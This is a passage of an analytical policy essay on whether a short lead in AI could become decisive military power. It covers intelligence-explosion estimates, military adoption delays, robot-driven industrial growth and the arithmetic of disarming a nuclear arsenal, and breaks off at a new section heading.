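The bottom row shows why some people think that months could be decisive, although it is not a forecast, because no real technology reaches infinity. At r = 3, the leader's whole explosion would take about 81 days, so a follower 90 days behind would not have started when it ended. Cunningham and colleagues use the same reasoning to warn that companies with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in power. In the top row, by contrast, the follower is just as late, but after a year the leader has gained little from its lead.

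### What the estimates of r show

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition because it is closest to frontier AI, and they say a preliminary analysis suggested a value at least as high for language models.

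These figures come from years in which researchers had more chips every year. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of chips would stay fixed, so Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2. In the table, that range runs from a brief advantage to an overwhelming one.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that existing data are too weak to settle whether a software intelligence explosion would occur, and they recommend experiments. Researchers often measure effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas that come from other fields or pass from universities to companies. If a field's progress depended on uncounted work, its true r (the returns to research effort) is lower than the estimate.

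### How chips and training time limit an explosion

Finding better AI algorithms depends partly on running experiments, which need chips. If experiments limit progress, a million additional automated researchers would mostly wait for results. Eth and Davidson argue that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power.

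More worrying for the idea of an explosion is evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that progress in the main phase of training was worth a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme model in which capability is

min(A, T) × T,

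where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Better algorithms help only until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T² until the developer gets more chips, however clever its AI researchers are. They also offer another explanation, which is that developers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips, and would look for different ones if the supply stopped growing.

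A limit like this would shorten the leader's explosion, but it would also protect any advantage the leader had from chips. In the extreme model, a follower with half as much training compute could not get past a quarter of the leader's capability, even if it stole better algorithms. The leader's advantage would then last as long as its lead in chips.

The main phase of training a frontier model can keep a large data centre busy for months, and the new system can't help with research until that phase is finished. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model of self-improvement, alongside the strength of the feedback and how quickly improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson think that long training runs would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could finish each run in a third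 of the time and still train a system with ten times as much effective compute.

The feedback could later extend to hardware. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish the software loop from one in which AI improves chip technology and another in which it increases chip production. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops, in which AI earns money that pays for more chips, to be slower than the software loop. RAND's models of a self-reinforcing lead, which a later section covers, depend on this kind of economic feedback.

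### A burst that fades

Even if AI research accelerates, it may not do so for long. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI is likely to be much better at some parts of the work than at others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process then needed no computing power at all, training would become only twice as efficient. Other improvements have limits of their own. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

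In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI research agents to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that the agents contribute to frontier research but find only the easiest improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If so, an agent might make many improvements soon after a company first uses it and then very few.

The follower would gain ground when the leader's burst of progress fades. With r at 0.7, the leader's advantage in the table is about fivefold on day 90 and less than twofold after a year. If the leader's progress stopped completely, the follower would catch up in 90 days. The leader would have a few months in which its systems were at least three times as good, which might be long enough to break into computer networks but probably not to build a fleet of missile interceptors. It could also use those months to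 find a way past the bottleneck before the follower reached it, which would widen the gap again.

Even if software progress slowed over time, it would still be alarming if the first doubling took only a month. Eth and Davidson calculate that, with r at 0.7, software would then improve about 30-fold in slightly less than a year. They think this is perhaps similar to the yearly progress of today's best systems from software, chips and spending combined, but the improvement would start from AI that could already do all of the research.

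### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI is already accelerating its own progress. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself without any growth in chips or staff if

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1.

They put the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is the 6.5 from the estimate above. The second must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

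The best available figure is lower. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview said that staff estimated Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues count this gain from February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. The index rose 16 points between that month's best Claude model and Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain works out at about 9% a point. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% a point.

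This calculation could be wrong in either direction. It spreads the gain evenly over 16 points, although AI systems have probably become more useful to researchers with each generation. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts it at a factor of ten a year across the whole development process, rather than three. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, and Anthropic's self-reported gain would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than algorithms are improving, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

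Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not happening now but might happen soon. In a separate note for METR (2026), two of them write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They find no overwhelming evidence for any possible bottleneck.

### What AI contributes to AI research today

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the lines of code its engineers add each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since an AI system can write long programs that achieve little. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the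 time in April 2026, while the models released in 2025 did so about half the time. This comparison is more relevant to a possible intelligence explosion, which would need AI systems to choose good experiments, a skill they may lack.

The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and about $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart shows how much AI the researchers use, which may be very different from how much faster they make progress.

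Outside tests have produced less impressive results. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% had taken about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, though it stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but a leader hoping for an explosion would be in the same position.

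The companies' own tests also gave mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues summarise results in which AI models mostly did better than people who had eight to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely solved complicated debugging problems. Optimisation is easy to automate because a computer can immediately check whether a program runs faster.

Forecasts of automated AI research vary widely. In August 2025, METR asked experts and people with a strong forecasting record whether effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median forecaster 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. The two forecasts are compatible, since an AI system could do all of the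 research without making it much faster. However, Clark's company has an interest in the answer.

### A lead in which skills?

An acceleration might also be limited to the skills that AI research needs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback needs only narrow capabilities. An AI system could become much better at writing and optimising code without getting much better at tasks where good data are scarce or answers take a long time to check. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, although a narrow system might discover something that makes AI better at everything, such as a way to learn from very few examples.

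In a military contest, the leader would probably pull ahead first in software, including hacking, and in mathematics. It might pull ahead much later in finding submarines, where the AI would need data from the ocean, or in running a military campaign, which people can't repeat thousands of times to see what works. Measuring the lead by how well AI improves AI could therefore overstate the leader's advantage against a rival's nuclear forces.

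## How long it takes to turn an AI lead into military power

Conversion time, the C in the first section's inequality, is the time from a research result to a military capability in use at scale. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon's largest weapon programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, and use at scale takes longer still. By contrast, the US Army built a chatbot for its recruiters in less than three months, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The value of a short AI lead depends largely on whether the new capability takes months to develop, like the chatbot, or years, like a major weapon.

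### From a design to a weapon in use

An American AI system might design an interceptor that can hit missiles today's interceptors miss. AI would probably shorten the design step most, since it could compare thousands of variants in simulation before anyone built one. But the design may call for parts that don't work reliably yet. The Pentagon has a faster route for new technology, the "middle tier" pathway, which is meant to take five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and that some ended without anything the forces could use. Better AI would help with immature parts only as far as simulations can replace experiments.

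Testing can take years even when the weapon already flies. Operational tests of the F-35 fighter lasted from December 2018 to September 2023, largely because the testers were waiting for a simulator of enemy defences that they could not recreate on a range. AI could quickly write much of such a simulator, but the testers would still have to check it against real flights. Trials with soldiers also turn up problems that simulations leave out. The Army made nearly 10,000 of the first two versions of its Integrated Visual Augmentation System headset. GAO reports that they do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

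The interceptor then needs a factory. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a company with massive demand and unlimited money could build a robot factory in China in six to nine months. Similar projects elsewhere typically take two years or more, although American firms can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. An interceptor factory would probably take longer, because it has to handle rocket motors and explosives. AI could plan the work, but until robots can do manual labour, people have to put up the building and install the machines.

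Procurement is slow even for weapons the armed forces already own. The Defense Logistics Agency needs two to five years to buy, produce and deliver some weapon parts, its chief information officer said in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The agency hopes to use AI to predict shortages and order earlier. That should help with parts it has bought before, but the agency has no purchase history for a new interceptor. Some delays come from incentives that AI does not change. GAO says that officials rush to sign large development contracts to avoid losing their budgets to other programmes, and that they often measure success by money spent.

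The people who use the weapon also need training. The Army's AI Scholars programme, which sends officers to graduate school and then to a post where they apply what they learned, takes four years. AI tutors might shorten the teaching, but they wouldn't fix the programme's effect on officers' careers. The Modern War Institute reports that graduates do worse in promotions than other officers because they return too late for the assignments that lead to promotion.

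Doctrine, the agreed way of fighting, may be the slowest step. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973 prompted the US Army to rewrite its main field manual in 1976. The new manual met heavy criticism, and the Army replaced it in 1982, nine years after the war. AI could run far more war games than human staffs can, but commanders would still have to believe the results and retrain their units.

These steps overlap, so their durations can't be added to get a total, and a war can shorten them without any help from AI. Denain and Rivière calculate that American fighter production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. But the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government spending.

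The time required also depends heavily on the type of weapon. After Russia invaded Ukraine, production of small piloted drones, which began in workshops without conventional factories, rose to more than two million a year. American and European production of artillery shells, which had been flat, grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. Submarines take much longer to build. The US Navy ordered the first of its Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and expects its first patrol around 2030.

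### How quickly software gets into use

Software doesn't have to be manufactured, and units can improve it while they use it. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force, told an AI conference that his team built an AI agent in a tent at Fort Campbell alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, MeriTalk reported. The agent cut the time for one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Targeting software can also be fielded quickly. The Pentagon started Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out objects in drone video, in April 2017 and was using a first version against Islamic State by that December.

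Software often arrives late. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's AI platform. Staff got access on 31 August, almost seven months later, although the Pentagon has aimed since January to adopt commercial models within 30 days of their release. The delay was about as long as the average American lead over Chinese models, which Epoch AI puts at seven months.

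Planning software at a headquarters can run in a distant data centre, but a drone or a ship may lose its connection in a war. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, reports that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors. In March 2026 the Army announced a project to develop AI that works without reliable communications, but the work is at an early stage. A strong model on a ship or aircraft has to run on different chips and use less power, so deploying it involves some of the delays of fielding new hardware.

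A government can also lose access to its own country's best models. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks. In the contract talks that followed, it refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A judge ruled the label unlawful in August.

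### How much AI the two militaries use

The Pentagon's use of AI has grown quickly. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 80,000 staff used commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million did by June 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026). By April, staff had made 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, the platform had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026). That is 57% of the workforce if the estimate of 3.5 million people is used, or 67% if the estimate is 3 million.

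Most use of GenAI.mil is office work. Its versions of ChatGPT and Grok can handle sensitive material but not classified material. In *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a person familiar with the military's use of ChatGPT pointed to personnel, logistics and contracting documents. Michael's example was a report to Congress that used to take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. Saving that time is useful, but it doesn't show that AI makes a brigade fight better.

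The Pentagon office meant to make AI safe to use in combat has grown much more slowly. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) summarises a GAO report on the office, which has overseen the responsible use of military AI since 2022. By February 2026 it had filled three of the ten posts set aside for this work, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan were unfinished by April. An army can hand out AI tools in months but take years to learn when to trust them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the staff shortage could make it harder to teach troops when not to rely on a machine's judgement.

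China publishes no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot say with confidence which military is ahead in adoption. The Cipher Brief reports that China is fielding autonomous drones rapidly and that its military is using DeepSeek's models to modernise its health service. The Modern War Institute argues that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which moves commercial technology into the armed forces, gives it an advantage in speed even though its AI is not better. But this describes the system's design, and systems designed for speed, such as the Pentagon's middle-tier pathway, can still be slow.

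### The case that a lead of months is worth little

The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over Chinese open models at three to seven months and calls it "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, says in the same article that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, secure places to run, clear authority to act, and links to older systems not designed for AI. Once models are good enough, he argues, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster.

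This is a good argument about the present lead, which is small in capability as well as in months. It is weaker for the scenario in the previous section, where a few months might separate very different systems. A delay alone doesn't cancel a lead, because the follower's armed forces are slow too. A long delay hurts the leader because it gives the follower years to notice the lead, copy or steal the systems, or prepare a defence, and because small differences in how fast the two sides turn AI into military power can outweigh a lead of months.

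People who still think a short lead could be decisive usually point to a weapon that needs almost no further development or production, or to robots that build military hardware much faster than people can.

### The wonder weapon

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND listed the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" as the first of five security problems that AGI might create. Mitre (2025) presented these problems to a Senate subcommittee the next month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of human programmers. His example of a wonder weapon is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's networks that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the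 enemy unable to retaliate with cyberattacks.

In this case the weapon is the model and the computers it runs on, so it skips most of the steps an interceptor goes through. Recent events make this more plausible. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the US government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, because the models' hacking abilities had become so strong. The government did not have to wait for anyone to turn the model into a product.

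Turning the lead into a usable attack still takes some work, however. The attacker has to get into the important networks, learn what runs on them, and strike them all at about the same time. It can practise on copies of common software, but practising on the rival's real systems risks discovery. The introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues makes the same point about Fearon's subject, a disarming nuclear strike, which no state can test in the real world. A state with the lead might have the capability after a few weeks and still not know whether it would work. Mitre himself recommends that the government look for ways to build a wonder weapon by giving operators the AI, enough computing power and the right networks to experiment with. A government that starts this work only after the breakthrough will use up part of its lead doing it.

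The first cyber strike Mitre describes would also leave the rival's nuclear weapons in place, unless it reached the systems that control them. It could therefore change the balance in a regional war without giving a decisive military advantage. Mitre adds that, in past military innovation, being able to adopt a technology mattered more than making the breakthrough first.

### Robots that build robots

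Factories might stop being slow if machines could do all the work in them, including building more machines. Researchers at Forethought called this possibility an "industrial explosion" in 2025. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, has since used US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast it could go.

Binder argues that labour limits growth today. A country that builds twice as many factories can't staff them, so it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If AI can do all cognitive work, he argues, it can also operate robots, so an economy can manufacture its own workers. It can then reinvest nearly all its output, and growth compounds. He finds that output would double about once a year with the production methods of 2017 and no new technology. It would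 double in well under two years with construction delays included, and every 20 months if people consumed half the output.

These growth rates are for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects the first doubling from today's economy to take several years for total production and about four years for electricity generation. He writes that "a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production", which is correct if production doubles every year. The table shows the production advantage that other leads would give, assuming that both sides start with equal industries and grow at the same constant rate.

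| Doubling time | Six-month lead | Two-year lead | Three-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (fully automated economy) | 1.4 times the follower's output | 4 times | 8 times |
| 20 months (half the output consumed) | 1.2 times | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| 4 years (electricity at the start) | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |

A six-month lead gives the leader at most 40% more production in any row of the table, which is a modest advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. A three-year lead could give an overwhelming advantage, but only after the economy has automated. The two sides may also start with unequal industrial bases. If the follower's were twice the leader's, a leader whose production doubled every year would need a one-year head start just to draw level.

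When one state leads another in AI by a few years, delays of a few years in adopting it determine which has more weapons. Binder calls such delays "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, which is fair if the question is whether an industrial explosion will happen at all.

Denain and Rivière studied the start of such a boom in more detail. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, and that output has been doubling every six months. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, they think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of precision gears for the joints, which is now enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Drones need neither these gears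 nor purpose-built factories, and making 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable, up from about 16 million in 2025.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and workers run the expansion. They leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after companies have deployed many capable robots. Binder includes robots building robots and expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years. The two estimates still differ less than their assumptions suggest, at least for the first three years, because people build the factories in that period. A lead of months is most fragile during those years.

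Suppose the United States leads, and China reaches the same AI six months later. If American companies need 24 months to build new robot factories and Chinese companies need nine, the Chinese factories open in month 15, nine months before the American ones. If the United States instead converted its car plants, which would take ten months, it would be five months ahead of China, provided it had enough plants to convert and could get the gears. Chinese suppliers are expanding gear production fastest.

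### Limits on genius and speed in battle

Even a well-equipped leader has to beat an enemy who reacts. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper for Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that AGI would help armies mainly by making better decisions and making them faster, and that both advantages are smaller than they look. He says he is not equipped to judge how likely AGI is and writes only about what it would do in war.

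Weisiger's argument about intelligence comes from game theory, in which a sensible enemy avoids being predictable. If a defender can hold only one of two roads and chooses by tossing a coin, an attacker who must commit to one road will meet the defender half the time, however clever the attacker is. His historical case is Germany's defeat of France in 1940, which depended on the French and British being slow to see that the main attack was coming through the Ardennes. AGI might have found the same plan, but it would still have been a gamble. Against troops who have dug in and spread out, even the attack with the fewest losses "would still be far from free".

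A coin toss makes the defender's choice of road unpredictable, but an attacker with good enough sensors can see which road the defender holds, and one with enough drones can attack along both. Weisiger's argument is therefore strong against the idea that intelligence alone wins wars, but weaker when the side with the AI lead also has more machines and better sensors. He acknowledges that an AGI able to fight at superhuman speed could use drone swarms to overwhelm local defences, or make the battlefield almost transparent.

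Weisiger doubts that such an advantage would last. In Ukraine each new use of drones has met jamming or simple netting, and any system that gives one side an edge becomes the other side's main target. Firepower is now so heavy that few systems survive for long near the front. An army that fights with AI-driven machines would therefore lose them constantly, and how fast factories could replace them would limit how much the army gained from its speed. The same AI would also make well-supplied defensive positions harder to attack. Weisiger also expects many of the benefits of speed to come before AGI, when both sides may have them.

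Ukraine is imperfect evidence for a war between states with very different AI, because the two armies there are close enough in technology that each can copy or counter the other within months. A leading state whose AI found a response to each countermeasure within days might keep its edge longer, at least where the response is a software change. But Weisiger also warns that a new military AI would probably have blind spots, because today's systems make basic mistakes despite their impressive problem-solving. These blind spots would be worst when the system is new, which is when a state with a lead of only months would have to use it.

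His view of cyberattack is similar. He notes that Russia had strong reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and still did not disable the country, and that AGI has no reliable way into a computer that isn't connected to a network. The Stuxnet worm did damage centrifuges at an isolated Iranian enrichment plant, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive. But that attack took long preparation against a single known site, and a disarming strike would have to reach a great many sites at once.

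### Six months and three years compared

A simple calculation shows which combinations of lead and capability leave the leader enough time. It uses these assumptions:

- The follower reaches the leader's present AI after exactly six months or exactly three years. Automated research doesn't widen the lead, and leaks don't shorten it.
- Software takes seven months to convert, about as long as ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil.
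- Hardware takes 60 months, the Pentagon's target for its faster pathway and less than half the 12-year average for major programmes.
- The leader needs three months to use the capability once it exists, as in the first section.

| Lead | Capability | Months to convert and use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Software | 10 | 4 months too late |
| 3 years | Software | 10 | 26 months to spare |
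| 6 months | Hardware | 63 | 57 months too late |
| 3 years | Hardware | 63 | 27 months too late |

Only a three-year lead in software is long enough. A six-month software lead would be enough if the leader could put new software into military use within three months, as the Army did with its recruiting chatbot. If the Pentagon met its 30-day target, it would have two months to spare. An attack on a rival's military networks is much harder to prepare than a chatbot, but AI could do most of that work itself. For hardware, a three-year lead would be enough only if conversion took 33 months or less, a little over half the Pentagon's target time.

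This test is strict, because the follower must convert its AI into a capability too. The time for which the leader has the capability and the follower doesn't is

*M* = *L* + *C*_follower − *C*_leader,

where *L* is the lead and the two *C* terms are the conversion times. If both sides take equally long, the leader has the capability to itself for the whole lead, whether conversion takes seven months or 60. But if the follower converts hardware just 10% faster, in 54 months, a six-month lead disappears. To cancel a three-year lead, it would have to finish in 24 months. In software, where the leader takes seven months, the follower would have to convert in one month to cancel a six-month lead. Differences between bureaucracies therefore threaten a short lead in hardware far more than the same lead in software.

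The advantage of having the hardware first also depends on how much of it the leader's factories can make before the follower has it too. A plant that makes 100 interceptors a month would produce 600 during a six-month lead, or 3,600 during a three-year lead, before the follower had its first.

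## What a rival with nearly as good AI and nuclear weapons can still do

A leader that gets a new weapon six months before its rival still has to use it against an opponent with good AI. If the follower is seven months behind, the average Chinese lag since 2023, its systems are roughly as good as the leader's were seven months ago. That may be good enough for some military tasks. For example, a decoy that fools the enemy's sensors works even if the leader's AI could have designed a better one. For other tasks, the result depends on how much better the leader's AI is than the follower's. If the follower's AI has already checked a piece of software for flaws, the leader's AI has to find flaws that the follower's AI could not.

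### Where second-best AI is enough

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It advises the US military to use AI to field forces in large numbers, deceive the enemy, withstand cyber attacks and support "mission command", in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. A rival with slightly worse AI could do most of this too.

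Their case for quantity starts with an example from 1945. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, but three times as many P-51Ds would have cancelled that advantage. In the attrition equations behind this result, which a later section covers, an advantage in numbers is squared, so a leader facing twice as many machines would need machines more than four times as effective. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that a nine-to-one edge is probably about the most a side can expect against a sophisticated opponent.

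Large forces are also getting cheaper to build. Burdette and colleagues estimate that one piloted J-20, China's stealth fighter, costs as much as 4.7 robotic fighters roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie. Second-best AI is enough if the follower can build more machines than the leader. But if the leader builds cheap robots too, the follower loses its price advantage and has to outproduce the leader. The nine-to-one ceiling also comes from wars between human pilots, so a large AI lead might break it.

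Burdette and colleagues expect hiders to keep up with finders. They describe "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. The finder has to work out which reports from different sensors refer to the same object, a difficulty that Edward Geist (one of Burdette's co-authors) and Marjory Blumenthal described in War on the Rocks in 2019. If three sensors each report 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10^36 ways to match up the reports, and adding 20 convincing decoys raises that to about 7 × 10^95.

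Computer scientists class this kind of problem as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly. Planning delivery routes is also NP-hard, but companies do it every day because a good approximate answer is enough. Better AI might find better approximations here too. A stronger limit is that no AI system can analyse information its sensors never collected, so a follower that hides things well can limit what even a superhuman AI can find.

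The same argument applies to command. Burdette and colleagues expect mission command to survive because front-line units know things that headquarters doesn't, and vice versa. They don't expect it to give way to a single machine general or to swarms that decide everything for themselves, as some people predict. If missing information limits commanders, a somewhat smarter AI at headquarters gives the leading side little advantage.

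*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes how a small gap in planning ability could still matter a great deal. Some moves, such as a reorganisation of supplies, look attractive and turn out badly only several steps later. Suppose the harm appears at the ninth step. A leader whose AI can reliably plan ten steps ahead can set this trap, and a follower that can plan only eight will miss the harm and make the move. The trap would fail against a follower that could plan nine. It is unclear how often real campaigns contain such traps, and the confusion of war makes long plans unreliable for both sides.

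Cyber conflict is probably where second-best AI is least reliable. An attacker needs to find only one flaw in the millions of lines of code that a defender has to protect. Burdette and colleagues think AI could start to reverse this by helping programmers write code with far fewer flaws. The follower could do the same, but its armed forces would keep running old software for years. If the leader's AI can find 1,000 serious flaws in that software, and the follower's AI finds and repairs 95% of them first, the leader can still exploit the other 50. Defensive AI also gives attackers a new target, since taking over the system that monitors a network may let them control all of it.

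### What a disarming strike has to achieve

Winning these contests could decide a conventional war, but the rival would still have its nuclear weapons. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace listed three ways to defeat a second-strike force. The attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

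Suppose the rival has 300 warheads, about half of most public estimates of China's stockpile. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, 15 survive on average. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95^300, or about one in five million. For an even chance that none survives, the success rate *p* has to satisfy

*p*^300 = 0.5,

which gives a *p* of about 99.8%.

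| Success rate for each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.8% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.97% | 0.09 | 91% |

If the rival has 600 warheads, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.9% against each one for an even chance of stopping them all. The rival can halve the failure rate that the attacker can tolerate if it doubles its arsenal, which requires no advanced AI.

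The required success rate also depends on how much damage the attacker would accept. Fifteen warheads could destroy 15 cities. An attacker willing to accept up to three surviving warheads would need a success rate of about 98.8% for an even chance of staying within that limit. That is easier to reach than 99.8%, but few governments would plan a war in which they might lose three cities.

The attacker can combine methods. If a strike destroys 95% of the warheads and missile defences stop 95% of the rest, one warhead in 400 gets through, and there is a 47% chance that none of the 300 does. With three layers, each can be less effective. If the strike, an attack on the launch networks and the missile defences each stop 90% of the warheads that reach them, one in 1,000 gets through, and there is a 74% chance that none does. This is probably the most favourable calculation for the attacker, because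 no single layer has to be nearly perfect. But it assumes that the three layers fail independently. If submarine crews have orders to launch when they lose contact with their government, the attack on the networks stops no warheads, and three get through on average.

### Failures that come together

The independence assumption is also wrong for the warheads themselves, since many of them share a launcher, a submarine or a communications link. Suppose the 300 warheads sit in 60 groups of five, and the strike destroys either all of a group or none of it. With a 95% success rate against each group, 15 warheads still survive on average, but the chance that none survives rises from one in five million to about 5%. If all 300 depend on one launch network, which the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling, the rival can still launch 15 on average, but it has a 95% chance of launching nothing and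 a 5% chance of being able to launch everything.

Correlation therefore makes complete success more likely than the table shows, but it also makes failure much worse and limits the benefit of better weapons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker has made a mistake that affects a whole class of targets, such as tracking decoys instead of launchers. The chance of destroying everything is then at most 90%, even if every weapon works perfectly.

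Testing individual weapons does not reveal such a mistake. An attacker would need about 1,300 tests in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than 0.23% of the time, the rate needed for an even chance of no failures against 300 warheads if failures are independent. That is expensive but possible. To be equally confident that the chance of a shared mistake is below 10%, the attacker would need 29 successful rehearsals in a row of the whole strike against the real rival, and it can't hold even one. AI could run millions of simulated strikes, but they would all rely on the same assumptions about where the submarines are and how their crews would behave.

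Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with a stated certainty of 100%. The president might doubt the system, or believe it and still not be sure enough to attack. Winter-Levy adds that acting on the information could mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons, which he calls "a huge gamble". A government might accept that gamble if it thought it was about to be attacked anyway, but it seems much less likely to do so only to gain supremacy.

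### How hard it is to find the weapons

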